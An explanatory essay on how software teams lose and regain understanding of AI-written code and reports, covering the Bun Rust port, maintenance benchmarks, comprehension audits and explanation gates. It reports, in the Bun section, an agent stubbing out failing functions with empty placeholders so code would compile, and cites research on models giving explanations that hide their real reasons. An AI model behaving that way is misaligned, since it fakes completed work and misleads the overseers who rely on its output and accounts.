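Human reading is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Ben looked at Ana's billing function and noticed nothing wrong. In the fault-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants missed 11 percent of the planted faults even in code they had written. Automated checks therefore only have to catch more faults than people do in the hurried reading they actually give code.

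### Compilers and plain-language requests

A programmer can ignore a compiler's output because the code she wrote already determines what the computer will do. The programming language's rules define what each line means, and the output is correct if it behaves as those rules require.

Ana's request was much less specific because she didn't say how long a month is. The agent could meet it by dividing the price by either 30 or the actual number of days in the month. Its choice appears only in the code, so someone has to read the code to know which rule the company applies.

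The difference also affects how people find mistakes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues found more than 325 previously unknown bugs by generating random programs, running them through several compilers and comparing the results. The method works because correct compilers must agree on what such a program does, so a disagreement means that at least one is wrong. If two AI models choose different month lengths, both may have done what Ana asked. The disagreement would show that her request was ambiguous, but not which length the contract requires.

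Ana could have written a better request, such as "A month is thirty days, and no customer pays more than $30." People in finance could check that sentence more easily than code. But to write it, she would first have had to realise that the length of a month was an open question.

### Explanations written afterwards

An AI model can describe what Ana's function does, and she can check the description by trying a few dates. But if she asks why the function uses 30, she can't check the answer this way. The model might say that thirty-day months are a common billing convention. That is true, but the agent took the number from a help page.

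A model's explanation of its own answer can be wrong, even when given immediately. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The experiment used older models and multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how often current models explain code incorrectly.

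Some of the reasons behind code are also missing from everything a model can read. One developer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said they sometimes had to ask a colleague why code was written a certain way, "but the model has no way to ask". AI explanations can still save a maintainer hours of reading. They are most useful when they point to something the maintainer can check, such as a line of code, a test or a clause in the contract.

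### Replacing code instead of understanding it

Lyu and colleagues use the term "regenerative software" for an idea from the interviewee who made the compiler comparison. A team keeps the specifications, tests and tools needed to produce a program, and has AI write the program again when it needs a new version. The team would then have little reason to learn any particular version.

This works only if the specification contains everything that matters. Suppose the company deletes Ana's function and asks an agent to rewrite it from her original request. Only the old code recorded the thirty-day rule, so the new version might use actual month lengths, and charges would stop matching refunds.

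Trying to regenerate a component could therefore be useful even if the team keeps the old code. If the new version behaves differently, the team has found a rule that no one wrote down. However, the comparison reveals only differences that someone tests for. The interviewee was also describing a future way of working, and the study included no example of it succeeding.

### Tests and formal proofs

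Tests check only the cases someone thought of, and they can contain the same mistake as the code, as Ana's July test did. A formal proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by a computer, that a program meets its specification for all permitted inputs.

Suppose the specification for Ana's function is that the charge must equal the price divided by 30, times the days used. A proof that the function meets this specification would succeed, but the July customer would still pay $31. If the specification is that no charge may exceed $30, the proof fails and exposes the problem. But a function that charges everyone nothing would also meet that specification. Adding a rule that the charge and refund must total $30 wouldn't rule that out, because the company could charge nothing and refund the full $30. Someone who knows the contract has to notice what the specification leaves out.

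Yang and colleagues found the same kind of gap in CompCert, a compiler whose central parts have a formal proof. Those parts had none of the faults they found at the same stage in other compilers. But CompCert sometimes produced instructions that the processor could not represent, because the compiler's formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number.

Proofs can still greatly reduce how much people have to read. If an AI model writes 5,000 lines of code and a proof, checkable by computer, that the code meets a 50-line specification, a person may only need to study the specification. She has to study it closely, since a mistake in it will not make the proof fail.

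### Translating Bun in eleven days

Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had often crashed and leaked memory, meaning that it failed to release memory it no longer needed. Rust prevents many of the mistakes that cause these problems, either by refusing to compile the code or by releasing memory automatically.

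Sumner, who created Bun, first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the old code should look in Rust. Claude turned this into a written guide, and Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The first full translation took about two days and none of it worked, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Claude then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and worked on the failing tests until they all passed.

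| What stood in for reading every line | What it could catch |
|---|---|
| The Rust compiler | Code that broke Rust's rules, including many memory mistakes |
| Bun's existing tests, with more than a million individual checks | Changes in any behaviour that the tests covered |
| AI reviewers that saw the change but not the author's reasoning | Plausible code that would fail or did not match the original |
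| Sumner's monitoring and partial reading | Shortcuts by the agents and mistakes by the AI reviewers |

Human supervision mattered even though Sumner did not read everything. When he asked Claude to get the code to compile, it began replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders. The placeholders compiled but did none of the original functions' work. Sumner then instructed the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped a few hours later.

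The Bun port is strong evidence that AI can do a large, well-defined job with one person supervising. It was closer to compiling than most AI programming is, because the old program already defined what the new one should do. The tests were also independent of the translation, because they existed before it and did not depend on the language Bun was written in.

Bun's team did not have to accept code that no one understood, either. Sumner had the agents follow the old program's structure closely, and he says anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one. He also read "a lot of the code," comparing the two versions side by side. The team may find it harder to keep understanding the code as it reworks the translation into more typical Rust.

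### Faults that passed every check

Sumner reports 19 known regressions, meaning faults in things that used to work, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. In one place, the Zig code performed a necessary step inside a check that always ran. Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the version that users receive, so that version skipped the step and the feature sometimes failed, although it worked in the developers' test version.

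Another regression came from a placeholder that was never replaced. The original program reserved space for file names in blocks of 2,048, but the translation used blocks of 64, marked in a comment as a stand-in until a later phase. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that. More than a million checks missed the problem, presumably because none used so many names, and the AI reviewers missed it too. A person who read the comment might well have asked whether the later phase had ever happened.

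More faults appeared after the first official Rust release, version 1.4.0. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list at least 15 regressions in 1.4.0, including faults that affected network requests with short time limits and the deletion of folders. The notes do not give the causes. The port may not have caused all of them, since version 1.4 also added many new features and fixed more than 2,900 issues, according to Bun's announcement.

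These faults have to be weighed against the ones the port removed. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that 1.4.0 fixed. In one of his tests, 2,000 repeated builds used 6,745 MB of memory before and 609 MB afterwards. Prisma, a software company that uses Bun, ran a script that reproduced a memory leak. The Zig version passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 MiB in 4,096 repetitions.

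Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the port is in wide use. The rest of the account comes largely from Sumner, whose employer sells the model he used.

Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year, and says the team would never have done it by hand. The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of the original code. Requiring people to read every line would probably have left Bun's users with the old crashes and leaks.

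### Handing faults back to AI

Some developers in the study by Lyu and colleagues already repair code without understanding it. They ask an agent to diagnose and fix the fault, then run tests to see whether anything else has broken. The researchers note that this gets around the lack of understanding without reducing it, and makes the team more dependent on AI.

The study reports this practice as "53.9% effective", but the figure comes from a survey of 80 people who had built coding agents, not from a count of faults the agents fixed. Respondents rated each practice on a five-point scale from "very ineffective" to "essential", and the figure appears to be the share who gave a favourable rating. It was the lowest of the 12 practices in the survey, while regenerating software received 67.1 percent. The lukewarm rating is more telling because people who build agents might be expected to favour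 AI repair.

AI repair also depends on a model that the team doesn't control. Interviewees described agents behaving differently after a provider's update, even though the team had changed nothing. If an update makes an agent worse at repairs, the team has to wait for a better version or find another model, unless it understands the code well enough to repair it by hand.

### Agents that maintain a project for months

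A single successful repair does not show that an agent can maintain a project over time. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests long-term maintenance with 100 tasks from 68 real Python projects. In each task, agents start from an old version of a project and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the tests of a later version, on average 233 days newer. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements per round, and another changes the code to meet them.

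The score for each round measures progress towards the later version. Suppose the old version passes 100 tests and the later one passes 120. If the agents reach 110, they score 0.5 because they have closed half the gap. If only 90 tests pass, they score −0.1 because they have lost a tenth of the original passes. The overall score, called EvoScore, averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight to reward code that stays easy to change. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 have a plain average of 0.5, as do scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If each round counts twice as much as the one before, the first sequence gets 0.46 and the second gets 0.63.

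Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had passed before. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Even infrequent mistakes can produce results like these, because an agent that breaks a test in 7 percent of rounds has about a 23 percent chance of getting through 20 rounds without breaking any. The programming agent also could not run the tests, which coding agents normally can, and the researchers do not report how often people would have broken something.

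In another respect, the benchmark was easier than real maintenance, because the projects' developers had already decided what the later version should do and written tests for it. The agents never had to work out requirements themselves, such as whether a customer's contract defines a month as thirty days.

*EvoClaw* (2026) also found that long sequences of changes are harder for models than isolated tasks. Twelve models scored over 80 percent on isolated tasks but at most 38 percent when each change built on earlier ones and mistakes could accumulate.

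Chen and colleagues published their results in March 2026 and found that each company's newer models always beat its older ones, with larger gains among models released in 2026. Stronger models have come out since, including the one Sumner used, so these scores are no longer a good guide to what the best agents can do.

Results from the same benchmark suggest that AI-maintained code may become harder for people to take over again. On tasks that the models solved, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human developers on coding style, such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored worse on a measure of maintainability that accounts for the complexity of the code's logic. A reviewer could therefore find the code tidy at first glance and still struggle to follow it.

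### What can go unread

A team can skip reading nearly all the code in a disposable prototype, but it needs to know what data the prototype can access and make sure someone throws it away. If the prototype starts billing real customers, the team needs to understand it as well as it would any other billing system.

People also don't need to read the code inside a well-specified component, such as a converter between two file formats, if failures are easy to notice and undo. Someone still has to understand the specification, where the tests' expected answers come from, and which other parts rely on the component. Ana's function could become such a component once finance has confirmed the length of a month and the $30 cap, and the team has written both down. An agent could then replace the code later without anyone studying the old version.

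A team needs to understand its code better where a failure can injure someone. Suppose AI writes the software for a hospital pump that delivers medicine. Tests cannot cover every combination of patient, dose and equipment fault, and staff may have only minutes to respond when something goes wrong. People on the team should be able to explain what the dose-control code does, why it works that way, when it would be wrong and how to change it safely. They don't need to read the code that formats the pump's monthly usage report, provided it cannot affect the dose.

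People need to understand a system whose purpose is disputed, even if it never malfunctions. Suppose the Australian welfare system that Deloitte reviewed stops a job seeker's payment after three missed appointments. An AI model could explain that rule clearly, and a proof could show that the system applies it every time. Neither would settle whether three is a fair number or whether an appointment missed because of a hospital stay should count. A job seeker who loses her payment can reasonably ask who decided this and why, and someone in the department has to be able to defend the rule or change it.

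## How can a team find out what it no longer understands, and regain it?

A team can find the gaps in its understanding by randomly sampling its important code and reports and asking people to explain each one without help from AI. To close the gaps, practitioners recommend making authors explain AI-generated code before the team accepts it, keeping changes small, writing down the reasons for decisions, and working through old code together. A trial with beginners supports making people explain the code. The evidence for the rest is mostly practitioners' opinion.

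### Choosing what to check

An audit starts with a list of the code and reports the team relies on. Each item should be small enough for one person to explain in half an hour, such as the billing function or the market report. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues suggests looking every quarter at the files that change most often, checking which of them AI wrote, and testing whether two engineers can explain each one. This finds code the team will probably have to change again soon, but it leaves out reports, and it would have missed the refund program that stopped on 1 October because no one had changed it since spring.

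The team then ranks the items by how much harm an error in each would do. The harm depends on how many people the item affects, how long an error could go unnoticed, and how hard it would be to undo. The billing function ranks high because it charges every customer who cancels and an error could go unnoticed for months, while a script that formats a weekly usage chart ranks low.

Finally, the team randomly samples the items that rank high enough to matter. If people chose the items themselves, they would probably pick code they know. A random sample also lets the team estimate how many of the unchecked items would fail.

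### Testing one item

Suppose the team draws the billing function and the market report. For each, a colleague questions the person who would have to deal with it if something went wrong. The person being questioned may look at the code or the report but can't use an AI tool.

| | Billing function | Market report |
|---|---|---|
| Explain it | Why does it divide by 30, and when would that give a wrong charge? | Where does the 12 percent growth rate come from, and what would make it wrong? |
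| Predict the effect of a change | What else would change if it used the real number of days in the month? | Would the company still enter the market if growth were 5 percent? |
| Find a planted fault | In a copy, the charge uses the days left instead of the days used | In a copy, the market is worth €220 million today, but the projection is still €281 million |

A fluent explanation can be wrong, so the questioner has to compare the answers with the code, the contract or the sources. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, gives them one score for their account of how they worked and another for their explanation of the code. Ana could describe her session with the agent clearly and still be wrong about what the function charges in July.

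Predictions are harder to fake, because the questioner can check them by making the change in a copy. As in the earlier experiment, someone may find a planted fault from memory. A planted fault tests more if it breaks a rule in the contract than if it swaps a plus sign, because the person has to know the rule to notice the fault.

People should be able to see the code while they answer questions about it, because they could look at it in real work too. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* kept the code visible while participants answered four questions about how to maintain it, what it was for, what it would do when it ran, and how its parts fitted together. Participants had only two to three minutes, which discouraged them from leaving their reading until the test. A team can allow more time. If Chen needs ten minutes of reading before she can answer, the team knows she can regain her understanding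 on a quiet afternoon, though perhaps not during an outage.

An item fails only if no one on the team can answer. A stricter team could require two people who can, so that it doesn't lose its understanding when one of them leaves.

AI can write some of the questions. For *VibeJam* (2026), a platform for studying how people build websites with agents, researchers had a model write 27 questions about participants' own websites, then checked them by hand and found them all accurate. Participants averaged 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the questions covered only which features and functions a website contained. Someone who knows the contract would still have to think to ask about the length of a month.

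Teams have few precedents for such an audit. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* examined 95 code comprehension experiments from an earlier review and found none that measured how well people understood their own code. There is no established pass mark, so each team has to decide how many failures it can accept.

### Six failures in thirty

Suppose the team has 300 items on its list, tests 30 at random, and finds that no one can explain six of them. The best estimate is that 20 percent of the list, or 60 items, would fail. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from about 10 to 37 percent. A common way to calculate it is Wilson's formula:

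(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of failures (0.2), n is the number of items tested (30), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. This gives (0.264 ± 0.157) / 1.128, or 0.095 and 0.373. The team could therefore have about 30 to 110 items that no one can explain.

If all 30 items pass, up to about 10 percent of the full list could still be unexplained. If 10 percent of the items on a long list were unexplained, a random 30 would include none of them about 4 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 30).

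A larger sample narrows the interval slowly. With 24 failures in 120 items, the estimate is still 20 percent, and the interval runs from 14 to 28 percent. The team would have to do four times the work to halve the interval's width.

Small samples are also poor at showing progress. A drop from six failures in one quarter to three in the next is weak evidence of improvement, because chance alone would produce a difference at least this large almost half the time if nothing had improved. For a small team, the most useful result is the list of the six failures, because the team can start working on them immediately.

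### Signs between audits

A team can also watch for indirect signs that it is losing its understanding. Most of the signs in the table come from Storey, and practitioners added longer repair times as another sign. Each sign has other possible causes.

| Sign | What else could cause it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Developers avoid changing part of a system | It has few tests, or managers punish mistakes | Whether they can predict what a small change would do |
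| New colleagues take a long time to settle in | They have less experience, or no one has time to help them | Whether anyone can answer their questions about why the code is as it is |
| Repairs take longer | The system has grown, or better tests now catch the easy faults early | How much time went on wrong explanations |
| Only one person knows a part of the system (a low bus factor) | The team is small, or the part is specialised and rarely changes | Whether a second person can explain it |
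| Changes have unexpected effects | The code is tangled | Whether anyone on the team could have predicted the effect |

Unexpected effects are probably the most informative of these signs, because they show that someone misunderstood the system. When the refund program stopped again after Chen had allowed a five-cent difference, she learned that rounding could not be the cause. A team could keep a short log of such surprises and look for parts of the system that keep appearing in it.

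Practitioners also describe changes in people's habits, such as pasting an error message into a chatbot before thinking about what might have caused it. Another practitioner suggests counting the rules in a system whose reasons no one knows, such as the thirty-day month.

These signs often come too late to prevent harm. Ana's function worked from June until a customer complained in August, and it would have caused no slow repairs or surprises before then. A team with none of these signs may understand its code well, or it may not have needed to change the parts it doesn't understand.

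### Why scores should stay at team level

People will hide what they don't know if their employer can use it against them. If Ana's bonus depended on her audit score, she would have a reason to memorise answers and avoid unfamiliar code. Tavantzis and colleagues recommend measuring understanding only for the whole team and keeping the results out of performance reviews.

Individual scores would also be mostly noise. If five people share 30 items, each answers six. Someone who would fail 20 percent of all the items has a 26 percent chance of failing none of her six and a 34 percent chance of failing two or more. A manager who compared two such people could easily reward one and criticise the other only because they were given different items.

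The team still needs to know whom to ask. It can list the people who can explain each item without counting those who could not.

### A trial of required explanations

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested an automated comprehension gate with 78 beginners, all students or recent graduates of coding courses. The study randomly assigned them to write code by hand, use AI freely, or use AI with the gate, and gave them up to 90 minutes to build a web app for choosing university courses.

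Whenever someone in the gate group tried to insert AI-generated code, a window opened where they had to explain how the code worked. A second AI model scored the explanation from 1 to 5, and the code went in only if the score was at least 3. To pass, the person had to explain cause and effect, for example that the app waits for the database to confirm a change before it updates the screen, and not just say that a button adds a course. After a failed attempt, the model gave guiding questions and the person tried again.

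Afterwards, Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI tools and planted the same kind of fault in each participant's app. The app no longer waited for the database, so a course could appear on the screen and then vanish when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the fault.

| | By hand | AI without a gate | AI with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on tests of the app | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
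| Average time spent building it | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Participants who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The gate made building the app about a third slower, but people who used it still finished 24 minutes sooner than those who coded by hand. The share who could repair the fault was also 38 percentage points higher than among people who had used AI freely. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but the counts are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from about 12 to 59 points.

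The gate would probably help less at work than it did in the trial. The question in the window was about how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the information the app keeps track of), and the planted fault was in that part of the program. The participants had therefore practised the topic of the test, whereas a team doesn't know in advance which part of its code will fail. The gate group also spent 16 minutes longer on their apps. Sankaranarayanan accepts that the delay itself may have helped, and the trial had no comparison group that spent the extra time reading the code without having to explain it.

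The repair task also came right after the building task, so the trial can't show how long the understanding lasts. Experienced developers might gain less, because they may already understand much of the code they accept.

### Using a gate at work

A colleague can ask the author the questions. Tavantzis and colleagues advise treating a missing explanation as a gap to close before merging, which makes it easier for the author to admit she doesn't know.

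Requiring developers to explain every change before it is merged would take a lot of time. At the company described earlier, where each developer opened about 44 pull requests a month, a 15-minute conversation about each one would take every developer 22 hours a month, half spent explaining their own changes and half listening to colleagues explain theirs. Most teams would have time for this only with changes that might do serious harm.

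People can also pass a gate without learning much. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, 62 percent of the rejected explanations just repeated the request or the names in the code. At work, an author could ask a chatbot to write a better explanation and paste it in. A colleague can make this harder by asking a question the author hasn't prepared for, such as what the function charges someone who cancels on 31 July.

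Other gates make people think before they see the code. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) describes one in which the learner tells the AI what each step should do before it shows the code for that step. With this gate, Ana would have had to say how to divide up a month before the agent chose for her. People can also set their own gates, as the student in Ahmad's study did by rewriting AI-generated code before using it.

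### A diagram beside the chat

An optional aid may do less for understanding than a required explanation. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagram that shows what the main parts of a program do and how they relate, and that updates to highlight what changed when an agent edits the code. The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to work with or without the diagram. All of them used the same agent to make three changes to an existing program, each building on the one before, and then took a comprehension test with the program still open.

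Understanding was about the same in both groups. On the main measure, the median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without it. With only eight people per group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that the diagram can support comprehension.

This conclusion depends on which questions people got right, because both groups earned 44 points on the main measure. Developers with the diagram earned 37 points for knowing how parts of the program relate and 7 for knowing exactly where code was. Those without it earned 27 and 17. This pattern makes sense for a diagram that shows relationships, but it could be due to chance.

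The clearest difference was in speed. Developers without the diagram took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it barely slowed down.

All the developers passed every acceptance test, but most earned less than half of the comprehension points. All eight who had the diagram admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. Chou and colleagues gave them a better way to inspect the agent's work, but the tasks didn't require them to use it.

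### Keeping up with new code

Several other practices could slow the growth of cognitive debt, but their support comes mainly from practitioners.

Limiting the size of changes gives reviewers a chance to understand them. One practitioner's rule is never to generate more code than they can review in one sitting. An interviewee in the study by Lyu and colleagues said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and people had started to give up reading them. Splitting a 2,000-line change into ten parts takes extra effort, because each part must work by itself and be described and reviewed separately. The limit does little good if every part looks harmless and no one considers them together. For example, a reviewer who sees only the new code for charging customers has no reason to think about refunds, so the first part should include a description of the whole change.

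Simpler code may also help. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students understood their programs better when the agent had written simpler code. This is a correlation, but asking an agent for simpler code takes little effort.

A team can reduce intent debt by writing down the reasons for a decision, which is easiest when the decision is made. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) suggests that when agents write code, a commit should contain more than the code. For Ana's function, three sentences could be enough: "A month is thirty days under the customer contract. Refunds and the revenue report must use the same rule. Ask finance before changing it." Writing this takes a few minutes, plus a call to finance to check that it is true. If an agent writes the note, it may supply a plausible reason that no one has checked. A useful note therefore points to something outside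 the code, such as a contract clause or a person who can confirm the rule.

A team can also tell its agents to stop and ask when they lack information. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, about 84 percent of the agent builders rated this favourably. The instruction works only if the agent recognises that something is missing. Ana's agent had found a help page that defined a month as thirty days, so it might not have asked.

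Stricter rules for high-risk parts let a team spend its time where mistakes do the most harm. One practitioner lists payments, logins, data deletion and changes to a database's structure as high-risk. For these, the team might require a written reason for every change and two people who can explain the code. Such changes will take longer, and people under pressure may label a change "low risk" to avoid the delay. The team should judge risk by what the code can affect, not by its length.

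### Regaining lost understanding

If an audit shows that no one can explain the billing code, someone has to study it. The easiest way to share that work is pairing, in which two developers go through the code together. Some practitioners suggest retyping complicated generated code while discussing it, or letting an agent propose each line while a person types it. An hour of pairing takes up an hour of both developers' time, and it achieves little if one of them only watches, so the one who knows less should do the explaining or the typing.

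Storey recommends walkthroughs in which developers explain to their colleagues code they didn't write. The presenter could follow a real case, such as a customer who cancels on 31 July, from the first click to the refund. If she prepares for two hours and five people attend for 45 minutes, the walkthrough takes almost six hours of working time. She could try to skip most of the preparation by reading out an AI-written summary, but that is harder with a real case because colleagues can ask what happens at each step.

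Storey also suggests having an agent rebuild a feature with different tests or a different design. This could help if the developers first decide what the new version should do and predict where it will differ from the old one. If the agent also makes those decisions, the team ends up with two versions it doesn't understand. The rebuild may take several days, and replacing working code can introduce new faults, so the team might treat it as an exercise and keep using the old version.

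AI can speed up all of this by explaining unfamiliar code or quizzing developers about it. One practitioner cautions that generated explanations are a starting point and "not a substitute for the team deciding what it believes".

It seems sensible to favour practices that make people explain or predict something over those that only have them read. The gate trial supports this, and so does the earlier finding that the students with the best understanding of a program kept checking Copilot's suggestions against the code. Neither study tested pairing, walkthroughs or rebuilding, so a team that tries them should repeat its audit questions a few months later to see whether its understanding has improved.

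### Checking reports

A report can't be run like code, so it needs different checks. The case for these checks comes from failures, such as the invented books in Deloitte's report and the football match that was never played, rather than from trials.

To trace a report claim by claim, the team finds each claim's source and checks whether it supports what the report says. At five minutes a claim, a report with 60 claims would take five hours, so the team should start with the claims that could change the conclusion. The home battery report bases its recommendation on the market reaching €250 million, which requires growth of about 7.7 percent a year. The reviewer needs to know whether the source for the 12 percent growth rate makes growth below 7.7 percent unlikely. If she only tests whether the links work, as the Australian official did with Deloitte's footnotes, she won't find out whether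 the sources support the claims.

If the team saves its prompts, data and drafts, a reviewer can find out how a claim got into the report. The team should keep the first AI draft, the files the model used, and the name and version of the model. If the 12 percent appears in the first draft but in none of the files, the analyst knows that the model supplied it and that she has to find a real source or remove it. Saving the files takes little effort, but confidential data may need protection. Unless someone occasionally uses the records to trace a figure, no one will notice if they are incomplete.

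In an independent recalculation, a second person works out the main figure from the original data without looking at the first person's formulas. If an AI-made sales forecast leaves out the last row of the table, the two totals will differ. Checking the data as well as the formulas also reveals choices about what to include. Such choices explained most of the difference when other economists recalculated Reinhart and Rogoff's growth figure. A recalculation can take nearly as long as the original calculation, so it is worth doing only for figures behind important decisions. The second calculation is not independent if both people give the same file to the same model.

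Finally, a named person should be able to defend the conclusion before anyone acts on it. For example, a colleague could argue against entering the battery market and ask what would happen if the government subsidy ended. The analyst defending the conclusion should know that entry no longer makes sense if growth falls below 7.7 percent. This exchange takes perhaps half an hour. The team should choose whoever checked the evidence, not simply the most senior person. The head of West Midlands Police defended his force's report before parliament without knowing that one of its claims had come from Copilot.

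### Four hours a week for five people

Suppose Ben, Chen and three colleagues can together spend four hours a week on this, or 52 hours in a 13-week quarter. They rely on 90 pieces of code and 30 reports. They decide that eight pieces of code and four reports could do serious harm if wrong.

| What the team does in a quarter | Hours |
|---|---|
| List and rank the 120 items | 4 |
| Test the eight highest-risk pieces of code, one hour each | 8 |
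| Check the four highest-risk reports, two hours each | 8 |
| Test eight of the other 108 items, chosen at random | 8 |
| Have authors explain two changes a week to high-risk code, half an hour each | 13 |
| Work on whatever failed | 11 |
| Total | 52 |

The times are guesses, and they count everyone involved, so a one-hour test takes half an hour each for the person asking and the person answering. The team tests the highest-risk items first so that it has the rest of the quarter to work on any that fail. If three fail, it can spend between three and four hours on each, enough to study the code, call finance and write down the rule. If six fail, it has less than two hours for each, so it could repair the most dangerous ones and avoid changing the others unless it has to.

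Everyone on the team helps rank the items, but they may not know what some of the code affects. The eight random tests give them a chance to find an item they ranked too low, such as a small function that several others depend on. The next quarter, they can ask a different person about the items that failed, to see whether the understanding has lasted and spread.

This plan leaves 100 of the 120 items unexamined. Even if all eight random tests succeed, there could still be no one who can explain about 30 percent of the lower-ranked items. At eight items a quarter, the team would need more than three years to examine the remaining 100, even if no new items are added.

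New code is a bigger problem. At the rate of the company described earlier, five developers would open about 50 pull requests a week and have to explain only two. Two hours might be enough to trace a dozen of the claims in a 60-claim report and recalculate the main figure, which would leave most of the claims unchecked. The team can reduce the work by deleting code it no longer needs or by accepting fewer changes. It should also keep a list of the unexamined items where the person on call can see it.
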